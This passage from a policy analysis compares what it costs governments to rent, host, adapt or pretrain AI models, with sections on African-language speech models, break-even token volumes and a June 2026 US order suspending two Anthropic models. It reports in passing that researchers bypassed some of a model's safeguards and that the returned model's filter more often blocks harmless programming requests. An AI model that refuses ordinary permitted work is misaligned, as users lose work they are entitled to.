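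The phones are the main obstacle. ICTworks cites figures for 2024 from GSMA, the mobile operators' association. In Africa, 24% of people owned a smartphone, compared with 56% worldwide. A typical entry-level model in sub-Saharan Africa cost $39, which was 87% of a month's income for the poorest fifth. Only 40% of the continent's mobile internet subscribers went online with a 4G or 5G smartphone, and the other phones could not run a useful model. Even the Kenyan team's recording app failed on older budget phones.

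Memory is tight on smartphones too. A model with 2 billion parameters needs 1 to 4 gigabytes, and many of the cheapest phones have that much or less in total. InkubaLM would fit, but a model that small can do much less.

The cost of mobile data is a weaker argument for running models on phones than it seems. A 30-second question and a one-minute spoken answer, compressed for a phone line, take about 180 kilobytes. Downloading a 1-gigabyte model uses as much data as 5,500 such exchanges, or 46 years' worth at ten a month. Mobile networks now reach 91% of Africans, so a voice service on a distant server would suit most people better, and would also work on a basic phone. Models on phones make more sense for health workers in places without a signal, if their employer supplies the phone.

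Little evidence from the field has been reported. Kelebogile Mosime, who manages a 21-hectare farm in South Africa, told the BBC that an app called AI-Farmer gave useful answers in Setswana about insects and sick plants. This is one user's account, and the BBC report does not compare the app's advice with an agronomist's or show that the model runs on the phone.

Laboratory tests show how much local data helps small models. Diack and colleagues tested Gemma 3n, a Google model with about 2 billion active parameters, on transcribing speech in 19 African languages. Fine-tuning cut the share of words it got wrong from 98% to 43%, and the share of wrong characters from 48% to 17%. Many of these languages have long words, and one wrong letter makes the whole word an error. Even so, a farmer could not rely on a service that misheard so much.

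A specialised speech model can bring larger gains. Marivate and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's open Whisper model and cut its error rate in Setswana from 223% to 13%. The rate can exceed 100% because the model sometimes adds words nobody said.

Neither team tested the frontier laboratories' best models. In September 2025 Semafor cited a report that ChatGPT recognised only 10–20% of requests in Hausa, which over 90 million people speak. Frontier laboratories have replaced their models several times since then, so that result is weak evidence of how well they handle Hausa in late 2026. Developers of small models for Hausa or Kiswahili may already face the problem that Bangladesh's solar lenders had when the grid arrived. Frontier models will probably take longer to handle smaller languages such as Ikposo, spoken in Togo and Ghana.

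Even if a frontier model overtook every small one, the recordings would still be useful for testing whether it understands people. Brey described a South African chatbot for girls and women with questions about HIV, whose developers found that the underlying models did not know a common word for a sexually transmitted disease in men. The Kenyan and South African teams have each kept back 5% of their recordings as a hidden test. Donors could pay the teams to run these tests on every major new model and publish the scores, which would cost far less than another round of recording.

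## What it costs a government to build, adapt, host or rent a model

Most African-language projects run on grants of a few million dollars or less. A government with a steady budget has more choice. It can rent a frontier laboratory's model, rent one that runs on computers inside the country, host open weights, adapt them, or pretrain its own model. The cost rises roughly in that order, from a few dollars per official a year to many millions for one training run. Most of the extra money pays for secure access and control, and little pays for better answers.

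### Renting a model

Developers charge by the token, and they charge more for output, the text the model writes, than for input, the text a customer sends. OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* give the two companies' prices in November 2026. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* and the consultancy IntuitionLabs give prices for Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The last column assumes three input tokens for every output token.

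| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Mixed price, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8.00 | $40.00 | $16.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8.00 | $40.00 | $16.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | $2.00 | $10.00 | $4.00 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, open weights) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $2.15 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai, open weights) | $0.15 | $0.50 | $0.24 |
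| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | about $0.10 | about $0.50 | about $0.20 |

The Luna price is an estimate. OpenAI lists Luna in a discount tier where its other models cost half their normal rate, so the table shows double the listed price.

An official who makes 20 requests a day, at 2,000 tokens each including the answer, uses 8.8 million tokens in 220 working days. That costs about $141 a year on Astra, $35 on Sol and less than $2 on Luna. Software agents that work for hours on one task use far more tokens. OpenAI charges a twentieth of Astra's input price for text it has recently processed, which lowers the bill for an office that keeps asking about the same long documents.

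Renting serves fit, at least in widely spoken languages, much better than it serves secure access or control.

### Renting a model that runs in the country

OpenAI charges 10% more for its recent models if a customer wants data processed in a particular region, and Anthropic charges 10% more for work that has to stay in the United States. Amazon's cloud charges the same premium, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, and offers one of its two ways of calling that model only in Oregon. A government can therefore keep its data in the country only if the supplier has suitable computers there.

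A 10% surcharge on Sol would add about $3.50 per official a year. A contract for machines reserved for one government would probably cost much more, but governments rarely publish these prices.

Local processing gives officials some control over their data, but they still cannot inspect or change the model. It does even less to guarantee continued access, because the supplier remains subject to its own government's orders. When the United States restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, the order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so a server in Bern would probably have made no difference.

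### Hosting open weights

The large open model GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, which take up 753 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A machine with eight 141-gigabyte processors would hold them, with some memory left for running the model. Renting that machine for a year would cost about $210,000 at $3 per processor-hour, the price assumed for Singapore and Switzerland. On top of the rental, a public service would need spare capacity, engineers and security.

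In December 2026 Britain awarded Doubleword £2 million to give government departments access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure for 18 months, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). At an assumed $1.35 to the pound, that is about $1.8 million a year. The money also pays for research into cheaper computing, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of hosting.

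The main benefit of hosting a model is secure access, although the next version may come later or on worse terms. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence in June 2026. When it launched GLM-5.3 in August, it sold access first and delayed releasing the weights because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. The licence that followed apparently has a special clause for companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue. This would not stop a ministry from running the model, but it could affect a large cloud company running it on the ministry's behalf.

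### Adapting open weights

Adapting a model costs far more in staff than in processor time. AI Singapore's two version 4.8 models used about $40,000 of processor time at the same assumed price. The 41 people credited on them would cost $6.2 million a year if they worked full-time at an assumed $150,000 each.

This money mostly buys a better fit to local languages, along with a little more control than hosting alone.

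### Pretraining, alone or with other states

At the same price, the run that produced the large Apertus model would have cost about $18 million, and version 2.0 could cost up to ten times as much, or $180 million. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic, a frontier laboratory, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 550 times the cost of the Apertus run.

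Pretraining serves control and secure access better than the other options do, but not always fit.

Several states could split the cost of pretraining a model. Pretraining has a high minimum efficient scale, so the cost per user falls as more countries share one model. If five states split a $180 million training run equally, each would pay $36 million. *Three principles for growing an AI ecosystem that works for people* (Taylor, Kehler and colleagues, 2025) suggested that the national AI laboratories of middle powers work together in an "Airbus for AI", named after the European aircraft maker. It proposed that they build public services, such as a platform for trading green energy, but the idea could extend to a shared model.

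The partners would have to agree on which languages to favour, whose data laws to follow and where to put the machines. Each would also depend on the others for secure access. A country has little reason to join if the consortium plans to publish its weights, since it could adapt the model without paying for the pretraining, as Singapore did with Apertus.

### How many tokens make ownership cheaper

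A government that runs its own model pays a fixed cost every year, however little it uses the model. In return it avoids the rental price on each token. Ownership becomes cheaper above the volume

*V* = *F* / (*r* − *h*)

where *V* is the number of tokens a year, in millions, *F* is the yearly fixed cost, *r* is the rental price per million tokens and *h* is the government's own running cost per million.

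Suppose a model costs $30 million and lasts three years, so its annual fixed cost, *F*, is $10 million. If running it saves $1 per million tokens, the government needs 10 trillion tokens a year to break even, or about 27 billion a day. If a better model makes it obsolete after one year, the whole $30 million must be recovered in that year, and the break-even volume triples to 30 trillion tokens, or about 82 billion a day.

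The next table replaces the round numbers with the prices above and compares each arrangement with renting GPT-6.2 Sol at $4 per million tokens. It uses Z.ai's own price for GLM-5.2, $2.15, as the running cost, which leaves a saving of $1.85 per million tokens. Every row includes Britain's $1.8 million a year for hosting as a fixed cost. The adaptation row adds the cost of a team the size of Singapore's, and the pretraining rows add the $18 million Apertus run and about $6 million a year for staff, in line with the Swiss initiative's budget.

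| Arrangement | Fixed cost per year | Break-even, tokens per year | Officials needed, at 8.8 million tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host GLM-5.2 | $1.8 million | 1.0 trillion | 110,000 |
| Adapt an open model and host it | $8.0 million | 4.3 trillion | 490,000 |
| Pretrain a model that lasts three years | $13.8 million | 7.5 trillion | 850,000 |
| Pretrain a model that lasts one year | $25.8 million | 13.9 trillion | 1.6 million |

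Shortening the life of the pretrained model nearly doubles the break-even volume. The increase is smaller than the tripling in the simpler example because staff and hosting cost the same each year. A hosted open model is much less exposed to this risk because the government can load a better one onto the same machines when it appears.

These volumes are probably too low. Z.ai can keep its processors busy with customers around the world, while a ministry's machines would stand idle at night and so cost more per token. The calculation also assumes the government's model works as well as Sol. A pretrained model of Apertus's quality would compete with much cheaper ones such as Luna, at about $0.20 per million tokens. No volume would then be enough, because each token would cost more to produce than to rent.

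Doubleword aims to halve the cost of each unit of output. If it cut the running cost to about $1.08, hosting would break even at 0.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.0 trillion. The break-even volume is also much lower when hosting replaces Astra rather than Sol. At Astra's price of $16 per million tokens, hosting breaks even at 130 billion tokens a year, the usage of about 15,000 officials, provided that the open model can do the tasks they would have given to Astra.

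### Falling prices

The price of renting a model with a given level of ability falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, but doubted that the fastest declines would last.

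The price of an answer as good as Sol's would drop from $4 to $2.15 in less than five months at the slower of these rates, and in just over three months at ten times a year. After that, a government still running GLM-5.2 at $2.15 would save nothing. Its own costs can also fall if it keeps changing models. IntuitionLabs reports that Z.ai offered GLM-5.3-Flash, which has less than half as many parameters as GLM-5.2, at about a tenth of the earlier generation's price. A government that pretrained its own national model would have to pay for another one to cut its costs this way.

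The best models get cheaper much more slowly than models of a fixed quality. Anthropic cut the price of its top public model by a fifth between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40. A ministry that always rents the newest model will therefore benefit mostly through better answers, while one that needs only a fixed level of quality can lower its bills by switching to cheaper models.

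Open-weight models have probably lowered prices even for customers who never use them. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) describes growing pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

### How far open and small models trail

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as the time since the best closed models reached the score that the best open ones have now. Most of these estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the one from Britain's AI Security Institute.

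| Ability | Date of estimate | How far the best open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (AI Security Institute) | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Judging furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The four-month gap is an average since January 2026. Epoch AI puts it at 8 points on its general index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap has not clearly narrowed, but an office that would have been satisfied with a frontier model from last summer can now run a model with much the same ability on its own premises.

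Most of the models in the table are very large Chinese models. Smaller models trail the frontier by more, although Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. National models such as Apertus have done worse than either group. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' index, more than three times what Sarvam's larger model had scored a few months earlier.

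It is hard to tell from benchmarks which public tasks a small model already does well enough. The best-supported example of such a task is translating administrative documents, for which Ticino uses Apertus. The speech model adapted to Setswana might be accurate enough to sort calls by subject but not to record a patient's medicines.

Regular use does not prove quality either. A ministry can cheaply test whether a small model is good enough for its own work by giving a few hundred real cases to that model and a rented one, and having staff mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the small model does as well, it doesn't matter for that work how far it trails frontier models on a mathematics test.

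### What the rental price leaves out

The clearest case of lost access came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered the company's foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

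Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that applying the government's standard to every company would halt almost all new releases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it came back with a filter that more often blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming. At first, Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations.

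Bove (2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

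The practical damage was probably small, because few public services can have relied on Fable 5 after three days on sale, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The same order against a model that a tax office had used for two years would do far more harm. In 2025, the American aid freeze had already taken an established digital service, the famine warning website, offline.

A government can treat its own hosted model as insurance. If it has a 10% chance each year of losing access for 19 days, it loses an average of 1.9 days a year. Keeping the $210,000 machine on standby is then worthwhile if each lost day would cost the public more than about $110,000. An outage in a service that pays pensions could easily cost that much. An outage in a tool that drafts letters would not, because its users could switch to another supplier in the meantime.

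Suppliers also change their terms. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new customers, and models that existing customers have fine-tuned will work only until it retires the base models. A ministry that had adapted a rented model to its own forms would then have to start again. The price of OpenAI's fastest service for GPT-6.2 will rise from three times the standard rate to six times in March 2027.

Data exposure is harder to price. By default, Anthropic keeps the data customers send to its Fable models for 30 days to look for misuse. It introduced the rule with Fable 5 and acknowledged that it carried real costs with customers. Some organisations can get an exemption, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would store the data on the customer's own computers. Fable's safeguards also pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, so a public health agency or national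 cyber centre may not get the model it chose unless it qualifies for special access.

### Britain as investor and customer

Britain has spread its money over several of these options. The UK Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million to invest in British AI start-ups, in stakes of £1 million to £10 million. A company can also get up to a million processor-hours on public supercomputers. Those hours are worth about $3 million at the price assumed here and are a sixth of what the large Apertus model needed. The fund is therefore better suited to specialised models and tools than to a general national model.

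A separate scheme makes the state an early customer. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announced the scheme's first four competitions in August, on health service productivity, efficient computing, defence, and the security of AI agents. Winners can receive some of the money upfront and keep the intellectual property. By December the government was describing the scheme as a £180 million programme.

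The first two contracts, announced on 2 December, came to £5.1 million, less than 3% of that total. Doubleword received £2 million, and the defence company Arondite received £3.1 million to let the armed forces change AI models without replacing the systems around them. Being able to switch helps the government secure access without building or hosting a model, because a supplier's withdrawal does less damage if another can replace it within days.

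Denmark subsidised turbines that farmers had chosen, whereas in Britain officials choose the companies. The companies at least have to work with a department that has a specific problem, which gives the programme an early check on whether anyone wants the product. A stronger check will come when the development money runs out and the department has to decide whether to buy the product from its own budget. The state could also end up as both shareholder and customer of the same company, which would give it a reason to renew a contract even if the service was poor.

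Britain may also get a national model. Cosine, a young British company, is building one called Lumen Sovereign on the public supercomputer Isambard-AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* that BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and others signed memoranda of understanding to help shape it. These are statements of interest that don't oblige the companies to buy anything. The government pledged £400 million for sovereign computing at the same event in June.

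### Too little money or too much

In September 2026 a group of executives wrote to the UK government asking for at least £20 billion over five years. That is nearly twenty times the combined value of the fund, the procurement scheme and the computing pledge, which is about £1.1 billion. *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes their warning that countries without their own computing, models and procurement may become dependent on decisions made elsewhere. The letter's signatories include Cosine, BT and the computer maker HPE, all of which could expect to win some of the work.

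The executives are right that current spending cannot buy a frontier model, but neither could their figure of £4 billion a year. That is about $5.4 billion, roughly half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in three months. The money could pay for data centres, power and networks, which would support large-scale hosting and keep their value when models change.

Vota (2025), in *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap*, argues that perhaps 10% of uses, such as military operations, need local control, and that global models are better for the rest. He thinks governments, especially poorer ones, should spend their money on applications, regulation and skills. His example is Intelehealth, a telemedicine service that he says halved the time to diagnosis by tuning global models to local conditions.

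Vota cites the cost of training earlier frontier models, more than $100 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures overstate the cost of a modest national model, as Apertus showed, and greatly understate the cost of competing at the frontier in 2026. Either way, they support his advice not to try. His confidence in global models looks less justified after the events of June 2026, which he could not have foreseen. But he also recommends adapting open models, which a government can run on its own computers, so he objects mainly to pretraining.

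His estimate of 10% is a guess, but it gives a rough price for independence. Britain has about half a million civil servants. If a tenth of them needed a locally hosted model and each used 8.8 million tokens a year, they would use 440 billion tokens, less than half the volume at which hosting would cost the same as renting Sol. Hosting would cost about $1 million a year more than renting, or $20 for each of the 50,000 users.
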